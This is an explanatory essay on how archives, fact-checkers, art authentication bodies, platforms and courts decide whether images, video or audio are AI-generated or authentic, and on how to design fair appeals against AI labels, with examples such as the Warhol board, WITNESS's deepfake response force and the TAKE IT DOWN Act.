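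An authentic record can still be false. Murray and Sternfeld (2026), in *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, leave it to researchers and subject experts to judge whether an item's content is true. The tearful picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong, for example, is an authentic record of what the White House posted in January 2026, but it misrepresents her arrest. An archive could properly keep it as a record of the post, but would mislead readers by describing it as a record of the arrest. Items made entirely by AI, such as the chatbot transcripts in a novelist's papers, can also be authentic.

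### A donated video with no metadata

InterPARES lists eight conditions that support a presumption of authenticity. Suppose a woman gives a city archive a memory stick with a four-minute video that has no metadata. She says her late brother filmed it in 2019 and that it shows police breaking up a strike.

| Condition | The donated video |
|---|---|
| Names, dates, subject and related records are stated and linked to the item | Only the donor's account |
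| The creator controlled who could make, change or delete records | Anyone using the brother's laptop could have edited it |
| Procedures guarded against loss and corruption | None known |
| Procedures kept records intact as storage and software changed | It moved from phone to laptop to memory stick, and nobody noted how |
| Each kind of record had a set form | Does not apply to a private video |
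| Rules said who must authenticate records, where this was needed | Does not apply |
| The creator identified the authoritative copy | Other copies may exist, and nobody chose one |
| The necessary documentation came with the transfer | None |

The more of the conditions a record meets, the stronger the presumption that it is authentic. The video meets none, so the archive can't presume that it is authentic. But the conditions were written for organisations with filing systems, and most families' genuine footage would fail them too, so failing them is almost no evidence that AI made the video.

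The archivist next carries out what InterPARES calls verification, a detailed examination of the item and of other sources about it. The methods include comparing it with copies kept elsewhere, forensic analysis, and testimony from a trusted third party. The archivist could ask for the brother's old phone, look for other films of the strike, and compare the street with photographs from that year. If the brother sent the clip to a friend in 2019 and the friend still has the message, that practically rules out AI generation, because no system at the time could produce four minutes of realistic street footage. But the message would not show whether he had cut what happened just before from the clip.

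If nothing turns up, the archive can still take the video and note in the catalogue that the donor says her brother filmed it in 2019 and that nobody has verified this. Unlike a court or a university, which has to decide a case one way or the other, an archive can leave the question open for decades, until another striker's footage appears.

After accepting the video, the archive must meet a second set of requirements, this time all of them. It must maintain unbroken custody, keep the item secure, make sure copying does not change the content, and document each copy. These measures protect the video only from the day it arrives. If the video was already fake, the archive will preserve the fake, and a later reader could mistake careful storage for proof of origin.

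### AI material in the catalogue

Murray and Sternfeld's report, which came out of a working group led by the Library of Congress, is a call to action rather than a manual. They ask, for instance, how an archivist who receives a photojournalist's pictures can verify that nobody used AI to distort the event. They recommend research, shared tools and pressure on the technology industry. They think public scepticism about online media has not yet reached heritage collections, but expect it to if institutions do nothing.

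The group has been studying Content Credentials since January 2025. *New Community of Practice for Exploring Content Provenance and Authenticity* (Potter, Brador and Murray, 2025) lists the situations the group wants to work through, including donations that arrive with credentials and copies that an archive makes for researchers. Redacted records are awkward because blacking out a witness's name changes the file, so the original signature no longer matches. The archive would have to sign the redacted version itself and state what kind of information it removed.

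Government archives have more concrete rules, mostly for records that officials create with AI:

- State Records Office of Western Australia's *Artificial intelligence and record keeping* (2026) tells agencies to record the specific tool they used, its purpose and the records they expect it to produce.
- NSW Government's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and recordkeeping* calls for metadata confirming that AI generated a record.
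- National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* advises agencies to decide according to risk which outputs, prompts and sources to keep.
- NARA's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), issued by the US National Archives in August, explains how to decide which prompts, outputs and audit trails count as federal records.

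If officials follow these rules, an archivist in 2050 won't need a detector to know which memos a chatbot drafted, but the rules won't help with the woman's memory stick.

If the archive restores the strike video by sharpening faces with an AI tool, the tool fills in detail that the camera never captured, so a sharpened face might resemble the wrong person. The InterPARES requirements, which predate such tools, already cover this. The archive has to record who made the copy and when, how it relates to the version received, and what the process changed. If the copy is not fully faithful, users must be able to find that out easily. A suitable label would be "Faces sharpened with AI in 2026. Do not use to identify people. Unrestored version available."

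AI may also have written the catalogue entry. MARC, a standard format for library catalogues, has a field that shows whether software generated part of an entry. A reader could easily mistake this for a statement about the item itself. If software described a genuine photograph, for example, the display should make clear that it generated the description and not the photograph.

Catalogue entries sometimes turn out to be wrong. Under the InterPARES approach, an archive's certified copy counts as faithful until someone proves otherwise, and a declaration of authenticity holds for the time it was made. If a researcher proves that the strike video is fake, the archive should therefore correct the description, date the change, cite the evidence and keep the old wording. Deleting the video would destroy evidence of the deception and of what earlier historians relied on. Murray and Sternfeld point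 out that an archive's records often get separated from copies that circulate online, so the archive should also notify anyone it gave a certified copy.

### The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force

WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, launched the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force in March 2023 for cases that can't wait for better evidence, such as a recording leaked to a reporter three days before an election. It connects journalists, fact-checkers and human rights defenders with forensic experts. A private person accused of posting a fake would probably first have to interest a journalist, fact-checker or human rights defender in the case.

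The Force takes on some of the hardest cases, and experts volunteer through WITNESS's *Expression of interest* form. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that about 40 researchers and commercial specialists analysed dozens of clips during the pilot, and that the Force investigated six high-impact cases in depth. Audio fakes seemed the easiest to make and the hardest to detect. Commercial specialists give reporters access to tools they could not otherwise afford, but a company may be reluctant to admit that its own product failed. A finding should therefore name the tools and who ran them.

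WITNESS reports that some of the most advanced detection tools failed or gave unreliable results in 36% of the cases analysed, often because of heavy compression or a lack of similar material in the tools' training data. Experts can still reach a conclusion when tools fail, by finding an earlier copy or comparing a voice with known samples, so 36% is not the share of cases left unresolved. The figure also doesn't apply to ordinary files, because the Force receives unusually difficult ones. According to WITNESS (2025), tools are very accurate on videos of someone speaking straight to the camera with clear sound and no background noise, but most manipulated media is much messier. The cases may also be getting harder. Tech Policy Press' *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* reports that long, highly realistic videos and files made with several tools were outpacing detection.

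WITNESS's *Our Work on AI* lists a case that began in April 2023, when an opposition leader in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu released two recordings said to be of the state's finance minister, Palanivel Thiagarajan. In the first, the speaker accused members of Thiagarajan's own party of amassing illegal wealth. In the second, which was clearer, the speaker criticised the party and praised its rival. Thiagarajan said that both were fabricated. The news site Rest of World brought the clips to the Force, whose experts compared them with long samples of his real voice. They judged the second clip authentic but reached no firm conclusion about the first. Rest of World published the results in July, after Thiagarajan had lost the finance ministry.

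The experts were right to give a separate answer for each clip. If the second clip was genuine, Thiagarajan was wrong to deny it, which makes his denial of the first less credible. But it does not prove the first genuine, because someone could release a fake alongside a real recording to make the fake more convincing. The experts also attributed the words in the second clip to Thiagarajan without settling whether his criticisms of the party were fair.

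### Preserving posts for human rights cases

Investigators often find evidence of a crime in a post that the platform or the uploader may soon delete. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, a non-binding document published in 2020 by the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, and the UN human rights office, is the best-known guide to saving such material so that a court could later use it.

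For each item, the protocol recommends that the investigator save:

- the exact web address, the page's source code and an image of the whole page
- the video or picture itself, with any metadata it contains
- the context, such as the uploader's name, the caption and the comments
- the collector's identity and the time of collection
- a hash, which is a code that changes if anyone alters the saved file

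The investigator then keeps one copy untouched as evidence and works on another, and everyone who handles the material logs what they did. The investigator verifies the source, the file and the content separately. For a video of an attack on a village, the investigator checks who posted it first, whether the file shows signs of editing, and whether the buildings and weather match the claimed place and date.

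The hash has the same limitation as an archive's custody, because it shows only that the file has not changed since the investigator saved it. For a suspected AI fake, the saved context is often more useful. If the account posted twenty other videos from the same village that week, the examiner can check whether the same walls and people appear in them. If it is safe to contact the uploader, the original file on their phone is even more useful.

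### The Warhol board

Art experts were deciding who made disputed works long before AI could produce art. The Andy Warhol Art Authentication Board examined about 6,000 works in 16 years, according to Fortune (2015). Vanity Fair's *Judging Andy* (2003) describes the board's three grades: A for a work by Warhol, B for a work not by him, and C if the board could not form an opinion at the time.

The collector Joe Simon-Whelan bought a red self-portrait, dated 1965, for $195,000 in 1989. In 2001 a buyer agreed to pay $2 million for it if Simon-Whelan submitted it to the board, which gave it a B. Owners had to sign a waiver before submitting a work, and Center for Art Law's *Term of Art Authenticity* describes terms that let the board stamp "DENIED" on the work itself and change its opinion at any time. Stamping the work was a bad way to record an opinion that the board might later reverse.

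At first the board did not explain its decisions. The Art Newspaper (2004) reports that in May 2004 the board sent Simon-Whelan its reasons for rejecting two works he owned, and later acknowledged a change of policy after he threatened to sue. He sued in 2007, and a court dismissed his claims in 2010 after he ran out of money.

By then the Warhol Foundation had spent about $7 million on its defence. It closed the board soon afterwards, and other artists' foundations also stopped authenticating works. The Warhol Foundation's insurer had refused to pay, and settled only years later for an estimated $6.6 million, according to Center for Art Law's *Warhol Foundation Wins $6.6 Million Insurance Payment After Six Years*. Although the foundation defeated the lawsuit and eventually recovered most of the money, neither the waiver nor the insurance had protected it from the cost and delay of defending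 itself.

The board's independence was also in doubt because it was connected to a foundation that owned and sold Warhols. Simon-Whelan alleged that the board rejected genuine works to keep the foundation's own stock scarce. The foundation's side described the members as independent scholars with reputations to protect. The board's secretary told The Art Newspaper (2003) that the board had rejected about 15% of works over two years, but this figure doesn't support either side because nobody knows how many of the submitted works were fake.

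*Where are the 35 "fake" Warhols later reassessed as authentic?* (Dorment, 2013) describes 44 paintings that Warhol's printer, Rupert Jasen Smith, made without the artist's knowledge. Warhol's estate confiscated them in 1991, judging that they were not his work. In 2003 Vincent Fremont, who was both a consultant to the Warhol authentication board and the foundation's chief sales agent for paintings, suggested submitting them to the board. In June the board again concluded that they were not Warhols, but in October it graded 35 of them A and nine C, which allowed the foundation to sell the 35 as genuine.

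Dorment was a leading critic of the board, and the foundation's president denied that money had influenced its decisions. But the June minutes objected to how Smith had made the paintings, which could not have changed by October. Experts may change their minds for good reasons, but the board needed to explain why the method no longer mattered. Whether it mattered depended, as with a mixed work, on what counts as authorship. The reversal would have been easier to judge against a written definition of a Warhol, adopted before anyone knew which paintings would benefit from it.

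### A tribunal that appoints its own experts

The Court of Arbitration for Art in The Hague, whose rules came into force on 1 January 2019, was a response to problems of this kind. It can hear a case only if the parties agree to arbitration. Under the Netherlands Arbitration Institute's *CAfA Arbitration Rules* (2019), a single arbitrator normally decides disputes worth less than €1.5 million, and three arbitrators decide larger ones. The tribunal may hear expert evidence on forensic science and an artwork's provenance only from experts it has appointed. The parties can still hire advisers to help them question those experts, and can object within five days if they doubt an expert's impartiality.

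This stops each side from searching for a specialist who supports it, as people in AI disputes do when they try one detector after another. It also makes the choice of expert more important, since the parties can't call a rival expert to expose a mistake. Center for Art Law's *Cheers* (2019) objects that experts in practice don't separate forensic science and provenance from their knowledge of the artist. Similarly, an expert examining a suspicious file in an AI dispute will also want to consider the maker's habits and equipment. A tribunal that borrowed the rule should apply it to the whole question of who made the item.

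The court also wants the art market to accept its decisions. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes an earlier case in which two experts disagreed about a mobile attributed to Alexander Calder, and the judge found it genuine. Buyers believed the expert whose opinion the judge had rejected, and the mobile became practically unsellable. The court's arbitrators must normally give written reasons. The institute may publish the award, identifying the artwork but not the parties, unless a party objects within two months. Publication lets people outside the case judge the reasoning. An artist whom a tribunal cleared of using AI would also need its reasons published, because clients who never saw the evidence might still believe the accusation.

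The rules protect arbitrators and their appointed experts from liability as far as Dutch law allows. That is better than relying on waivers alone, but it removes one of the few ways to punish a careless expert. The rules also bar appeals to another body and let the tribunal correct only obvious errors, such as miscalculations. Reasons for decisions and checks for conflicts of interest therefore matter even more than elsewhere.

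### When to answer "undetermined"

An examiner who may answer "undetermined" can use a version of the cost rule for detectors. A definite finding is worth giving only when

chance of being wrong < harm of "undetermined" / harm of a wrong finding

If a wrong finding is ten times as harmful as no finding, the examiner should call an item genuine or fake only when at least 90% sure, and otherwise call it "undetermined". In an urgent case, no finding may be half as harmful as a wrong one. The examiner should then give whichever finding is more likely and state how uncertain it is.

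Fear of lawsuits distorts this calculation because the examiner also weighs the cost of being sued, not just the harm of being wrong. An examiner who abstains can still be sued. Center for Art Law's *Authentication Committees Disband* describes an owner who sued the authentication board for Jean-Michel Basquiat for up to $5 million because it declined to rule a painting genuine. The case was later dismissed and the painting deemed authentic.

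A verdict of "undetermined" can also hurt people. It could have prevented Simon-Whelan's sale just as a B grade did, and a politician can present it as support for a denial. The examiner can limit the damage by explaining why the result is undetermined. Readers who learn that the sound is too poor to test know to look for a better copy, while readers who learn that it was tested and the evidence points both ways know that a better copy may not help. The Warhol board's C grade included the words "at this time", which sensibly left room for new evidence.

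A verification group can report that a work's origin is "undetermined", but the body acting on that report may still have to reach a decision. An arbitrator, for example, must decide whether the buyer gets a refund, and can do so by ruling against the side with the burden of proof. If that is the buyer, the award should state that the buyer failed to prove the work was fake, and should not certify it as genuine.

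## Building an appeal route that corrects errors

An arbitrator who decides a case on the burden of proof will sometimes rule against the party who was right, and so will a careful platform or university. An appeal gives someone else a chance to find the mistake. How many mistakes reviewers find depends on how the institution designs the appeal, starting with what it tells the person who lost.

### The choices in order

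The notice of a decision can be a bare label, a standard paragraph or reasons specific to the item. Standard text takes little effort to write and does little harm when nobody objects, but it gives people who do object no specific reasons to dispute. Anyone facing a penalty needs those reasons. A platform could send everyone the short version and provide the specific reasons on request.

Institutions that withhold evidence usually say that disclosure would teach people to evade detection. That may justify keeping a detector's inner workings secret, but not its score, its version or the results of other tools. If disclosure would expose a victim or a witness, a neutral reviewer can read the material and give the appellant a summary.

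The reviewer can be the original decision-maker, a colleague or an outsider. The original decision-maker is fast and knows the case, but rarely admits a mistake. YouTube's Content ID, which matches uploads against a database of copyrighted works, sends a dispute first to the company that made the claim. This resolves honest mistakes quickly but doesn't help when the company refuses to back down. An outsider should review appeals against serious penalties.

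The reviewer can either check whether the first decision was reasonable or decide the case afresh. Deferring to the first panel makes sense when it questioned a witness in person, but much less sense when it only read a detector's score, which the reviewer can read just as well. The burden of proof should stay with the accuser, and the appellant should only have to point to a possible error.

Interim decisions during an appeal should depend on which mistake would be harder to undo. An intimate image should stay down, because nobody can recall the copies people save. A news photograph should stay up with its label changed to "disputed". An expulsion can usually wait until the appeal is decided.

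An appeal needs one time limit for filing and another for the platform's answer. People often learn of a decision late, so they should have months to file. The platform should have days or weeks to answer, and missing that deadline should have a consequence, such as the label coming off.

Free appeals attract some hopeless cases. A deposit discourages those, but it discourages poor appellants more than dishonest ones. It is better to charge nothing and restrict people who repeatedly file baseless appeals.

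A remedy should reach everyone who relied on the mistake. If a client dropped an illustrator because of a platform's label, a dated correction she can forward might help her, but quietly removing the label would not. The institution should also look for the cause of the mistake. If several successful appeals involve lab reports that a detector wrongly flagged, the institution should recheck every flagged lab report, including those of students who never appealed.

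Finally, the institution can publish nothing, a reversal rate alone, or the rate along with the number of decisions and appeals. Only the last option is much use to outsiders, and even it leaves out the people who did not appeal.

### The people an appeal does not reach

In the earlier example of a university where AI wrote 1% of 10,000 essays, a detector wrongly flagged 99 students. Suppose the university acts on every flag, 40% of those students appeal, and 75% of the appeals succeed. About 40 students appeal and 30 clear their names. The other 69 are still wrongly found to have used AI, and 59 of them never appealed.

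Better hearings would help only a little. If every one of those appeals succeeded, 59 wrongly accused students would still not be cleared. If 80% appealed and the original success rate held, 40 would remain. Cutting the detector's false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would leave about seven, because only ten students would be wrongly accused to begin with. An institution therefore can't use its appeal process to excuse a careless first decision.

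YouTube's first report on copyright claims shows the same problem. Content ID produced about 722 million claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed 3.7 million of them, or 0.5%, and won 60% of those disputes, so about 2.2 million claims were wrong. The other 99.5% may have been almost entirely correct, or many uploaders may have decided that a few dollars of advertising income weren't worth the effort of disputing a claim.

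A low reversal rate is just as ambiguous, because it can mean that the original decisions are accurate or that the appeal route corrects almost none of the mistakes. Suppose two universities each make 1,000 findings of AI use in a year, and at each one 100 students appeal and five succeed, a reversal rate of 5%. Each university then asks new reviewers to re-examine a random 200 of the 900 findings that nobody appealed. At the first university, the reviewers find two mistakes, which suggests about nine among the 900 and probably no more than 32. At the second, they find 40, which suggests that about 180 mistakes, and probably at least 130, were never appealed.

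The second university should also re-examine some of the appeals it rejected. If many were wrongly rejected, the hearings are failing to correct errors. If few were, the hearings work and the wrongly accused are not using them, perhaps because they have no drafts to show or fear a harsher penalty.

Reviewers auditing past cases should talk to the student and ask for drafts, without knowing what the first panel decided. If they just run the same detector again, they will repeat its mistakes and confirm wrong findings. The university can also mix unannounced essays from 2019, before ChatGPT was released, into the panel's cases and count how many it judges to be AI-written. At an hour per case, one person could audit 200 cases in about five weeks. If a finding turns out to be wrong, the university should erase it without waiting for the student to ask.

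### Copyright counter-notices and domain names

The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 lets a copyright owner get material taken down by sending the platform a notice. The person who posted it can reply with a counter-notice, sworn under penalty of perjury. The platform then puts the material back after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. The platform never has to decide who is right. If an uploader argued, for instance, that the claimant's picture came from Midjourney and has no human author, only a court would rule on that.

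Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield studied errors in this system in 2016, using a random sample of 1,826 removal requests, nearly all sent to Google's search engine. About 4% targeted material that plainly did not match the claimed work, and about 28% raised other questions about their validity, though some of those may have been valid. Yet platforms told the researchers that they received very few counter-notices.

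One likely reason is that a counter-notice gives the accuser the poster's name, address and telephone number, along with consent to be sued. In 2019 YouTube sued a man it accused of using false notices to extort money from creators. YouTube said it suspected he had used the address in a counter-notice to send police to a creator's home. The case settled. An appeal process for AI labels can work without disclosing anyone's address.

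Arbitration panels decide disputes over domain names. Anyone who registers a .com address agrees by contract to a procedure that ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses, adopted in 1999. A trademark owner must prove that the name is confusingly similar to its mark, that the registrant has no legitimate interest in it, and that the registrant registered and used it in bad faith. The registrant has 20 days to respond and can keep using the name during the case, but the registrar blocks any transfer. The trademark owner normally pays the fees, which start at $1,500 at the UN's intellectual property agency. Panels publish their reasons, and a registrant who loses can stop the name's transfer to the trademark owner by suing within ten business days.

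The Canadian law professor Michael Geist found in 2001 that complainants in domain-name disputes won about 83% of cases with a single panellist, whom the arbitration provider chose, but about 60% of those with three, where the parties had some say. Part of this gap probably doesn't reflect bias, because registrants with a real defence are more likely to ask for a larger panel. But the complainant also chooses the provider, which gives providers a commercial incentive to favour complainants. Any outside reviewer of AI disputes would have the same incentive if one side chose it.

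### Removal within 48 hours

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The requester must sign the request, identify the image, give contact details and briefly state a good-faith belief that the image was posted without consent. The FTC (2026), the U.S. consumer protection agency, began enforcing these removal requirements on 19 May 2026.

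The duty covers real images as well as forgeries, so the platform doesn't need to find out whether AI made the picture. This is sensible, because finding out often takes more than 48 hours and the answer makes little difference to the person shown.

The threat of legal consequences seems to matter a great deal. In an audit of X that Gao and colleagues cite, researchers posted 50 AI-made nude images before the Act existed. X removed all 25 that they reported as copyright violations within about a day, but three weeks later it had removed none of the 25 that they reported as nonconsensual nudity.

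The Act gives the person who posted the image no counter-notice. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that a platform is also protected from lawsuits by creators whose lawful content it removes in good faith. Ignoring a valid request, however, can cost the platform $53,088. If it values a lost post at $50, removal is cheaper unless the request has less than about a 0.1% chance of being valid. The real threshold is higher because the FTC won't penalise every failure, but the incentive still favours removal. The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) adds that the Act sets no liability for provably fraudulent requests.

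In a letter to the Senate, the digital rights group EFF, the Authors Guild and other organisations objected to the bill on grounds of free expression and due process. The strongest reply, which The Regulatory Review itself raises, is that Congress may have deliberately left out a counter-notice to spare victims a second ordeal. Someone who reports a forged nude of themselves should not have to argue with the person who posted it.

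That justifies keeping the image down and the victim's details private, but not refusing all review. Someone could use a false request to remove a photograph of police violence that contains no nudity. A platform employee could compare the image with the request in minutes, without contacting the requester. The FTC advises platforms to give each requester a tracking number and to explain any refusal, but its guide does not mention notifying the person who posted the image. If a platform ignores a request, the requester can complain to the agency through the process described in the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), but the poster has no similar option.

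### The NO FAKES bill

The NO FAKES bill would give people a property right in digital replicas of their voice and appearance. Earlier drafts gave uploaders no formal way to contest a removal, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The 2026 version adds a counter-notice. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, presents this as a protection for free speech.

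The protection is weaker than the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) suggests when it describes the content as returning if nobody sues within 14 days. In the text that the U.S. Congress published in June, the platform restores the content only if it "opts to", and no sooner than 14 days after the counter-notice. The DMCA, by contrast, sets both an earliest and a latest date for restoring content.

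The uploader also faces stricter formalities than the complainant. A complainant can sign electronically and must state a good-faith belief that the material is an unauthorised replica. The uploader must sign on paper in front of a notary, swear under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake, and specify whether the material is not a replica, is an authorised replica or is covered by an exclusion. If a politician called a genuine photograph of himself a deepfake and had a platform remove it, the photographer would have to find a notary and then wait at least two weeks, by which time the story would be old.

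Other parts of the bill would help her. Anyone who knowingly makes a false statement in a notice or counter-notice would owe at least $25,000, and failing to consider the facts in good faith would count as doing so knowingly. American courts have read the DMCA's penalty for false notices much more narrowly, and senders who sincerely believe their claims usually escape it, even if the belief is unreasonable. A platform that has registered an agent to receive notices would owe only actual damages if it reasonably believed the material was not a replica. A valid signed record from the photographer's camera could support that belief and give the platform a reason to leave the picture up.

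The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that senators from both parties had concerns, mostly about free speech. The industry group NetChoice called the counter-notice system "unworkable", while YouTube and TikTok supported the bill. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

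| | DMCA | Domain-name arbitration | TAKE IT DOWN Act | NO FAKES bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Platform removes the material promptly | Registrar blocks transfer; the site keeps working | Platform removes the image within 48 hours | Platform removes the material as soon as feasible |
| Reply by the accused | Sworn counter-notice | Written response | None | Sworn and notarised counter-notice |
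| Who settles a dispute | A court, if the owner sues | One or three panellists, then a court if the loser sues | The platform | A court, if the complainant sues; otherwise the platform |
| Return of the content | After 10 to 14 business days | Not needed, since the name stays in use | No rule | Optional, after at least 14 days |
| Price of a knowingly false complaint | Damages, which are hard to win | A published finding of abuse | None in the removal procedure | $25,000, or losses and legal fees if higher |

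For AI labels, the best features to copy come from domain-name arbitration, which publishes its reasons and leaves things as they are until someone decides the dispute. The 48-hour limit is also worth copying, but as a deadline for answering the appeal.

### One photograph before four bodies

Suppose the owner of a cargo ship reports it sunk and claims on the insurance. The next day, an agency photographer takes a picture of the ship at anchor. The agency posts the picture unedited, and a platform's classifier labels it as AI-made.

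The agency appeals to the platform and sends the camera's raw file. Nine days later, the reviewer finds that the platform's labelling rule does not cover this post and removes the label. By then thousands of people have seen screenshots of the label on other sites, where the platform cannot correct them.

A registry can help with those copies. The agency stored a signed record on the day of the photograph, and a fingerprint search using the screenshot finds that record, so anyone can see who signed the picture and when. The registry does not determine whether the label is correct, and it has no information on whether this is the ship in the insurance claim.

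Two years later the agency gives its files to a maritime museum. The archivist finds the frames taken just before and after the photograph, the photographer's assignment sheet and a harbour log that lists the ship. She catalogues the photograph as authentic, notes that a platform once labelled it AI-made, and supplies a certified copy for the insurance trial.

At that trial the insurer offers the photograph to show that the ship was afloat. The owner's lawyer produces a screenshot of the old label. The judge should give the label almost no weight, because only a classifier assigned it and the platform later withdrew it. The photographer testifies, the jury sees the neighbouring frames, and the insurer wins.

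| | Platform | Registry | Archive | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does our labelling rule cover this post? | Who recorded or signed this picture, and when? | Is the picture what its source says it is? | Was the ship afloat? |
| Standard of proof | Often unpublished | A valid signature and a matching file; no test of truth | A presumption based on custody, or verification; can stay open | More likely than not in a civil case |
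| Speed | Seconds to label, days or weeks to review | Seconds | Weeks to years | Months to years |
| Cost to the photographer's side | Usually nothing | Certificate or registration fees | Usually nothing | Lawyers, and perhaps an expert |
| Expertise | Software and high volume | Signatures and matching | Custody and context | Testing witnesses; experts supply the rest |
| Reach | Its own service | Any tool that consults it and trusts the signer | Users of the collection | The parties |
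| Appeal | Internal; in the EU sometimes an outside body | Whatever the operator's terms allow | Correction when new evidence appears | A higher court, mostly on points of law |

The photographer had to prove the same thing several times. But none of the four exactly repeated another's work, and the court depended on frames only the archive had kept.

### When two bodies disagree

A court's final judgment generally binds the parties on the points it had to decide. The platform in this example was not a party, so it could legally label the photograph again. Findings by the other three bodies are binding only as far as those bodies' own terms provide. Even domain-name panels, which decide thousands of cases a year, don't bind courts. One panel ordered the transfer of barcelona.com to Barcelona's city council, but in *Barcelona.com* (2003) a US appeals court decided the matter afresh and ruled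 for the registrant.

A court and a platform can reach opposite outcomes on the same photograph and both be right. Suppose the evidence had left a 45% chance that it was genuine and a 55% chance that AI made it. The insurer would have failed to prove in court that it was genuine, but a platform that requires 90% certainty before labelling a picture as AI-made would have had to leave it unlabelled. The platform would therefore be wrong to cite the court's ruling as proof that the photograph was fake.

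Anyone facing two conflicting findings should check whether both bodies examined the same version of the file and answered the same question. If they did, the better finding is usually the one based on more evidence, which the other side had a chance to challenge. The number of bodies on each side is a poor guide, because three platforms that license the same classifier have in effect made one finding.

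When a body learns that another has reached a different finding, it should reopen its own decision but be free to reach the same result. Deferring automatically would let the first mistake spread, and ignoring the other finding would waste good evidence. If the two bodies still disagree after that review, each should link to the other's reasons.

### A specialist tribunal or a shared panel

The photographer's repeated trouble is the best argument for a single specialist tribunal. It could employ examiners whom small publishers can't afford, decide cases consistently, and measure its own errors. Three designs are possible, and they differ mainly in where the tribunal gets its power.

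A legislature could create the tribunal. The closest American model is the Copyright Claims Board, which opened in 2022 inside the US Copyright Office and hears claims worth up to $30,000, including claims over false takedown notices. It is cheap to use and works mostly in writing, but the person accused can opt out, and people with a weak case have good reason to do so. A tribunal for AI disputes would need the power to bind unwilling parties and to order an AI company to search its logs.

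Platforms, agencies and publishers could instead write the same arbitration clause into their contracts, as domain registrars did. Domain-name arbitration works because every registrant has agreed to it, the question is narrow, and a registrar can carry out the decision by changing one entry. Disputes over AI rarely have all three features. A freelance illustrator has no contract with an anonymous accuser, and changing one entry would not restore her reputation.

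The most modest design is a shared panel of experts that reports only on technical questions. It would report what the signatures, watermarks and earlier copies show, and how often its methods are wrong. Each institution would then apply its own rule and standard of proof. The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force does similar work for journalists, but this panel would also serve other users and have steadier funding.

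One argument for leaving the work with many bodies is that the questions they decide differ, as the table shows. A tribunal good at deciding whether AI made a picture would have no special skill in deciding whether a student broke a rule on permitted help. A single tribunal would also struggle with the volume, since platforms alone make billions of decisions a year. Separate bodies can also catch each other's mistakes. If a single tribunal mistook a new phone's noise reduction for AI, every platform, publisher and court that followed it would make the same error.

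The shared panel keeps most of the advantages without making everyone depend on one ruling. It should take cases that several bodies face at once, or in which someone could lose a career or their liberty. Participating institutions should fund it through a fixed levy, and it should assign examiners at random so that neither side can choose them. It should also test its examiners by mixing items of known origin in with real cases, and publish the results. Because several institutions may rely on one report, anyone it harms should be able to ask for a review by a second team that has not seen the first team's conclusion.
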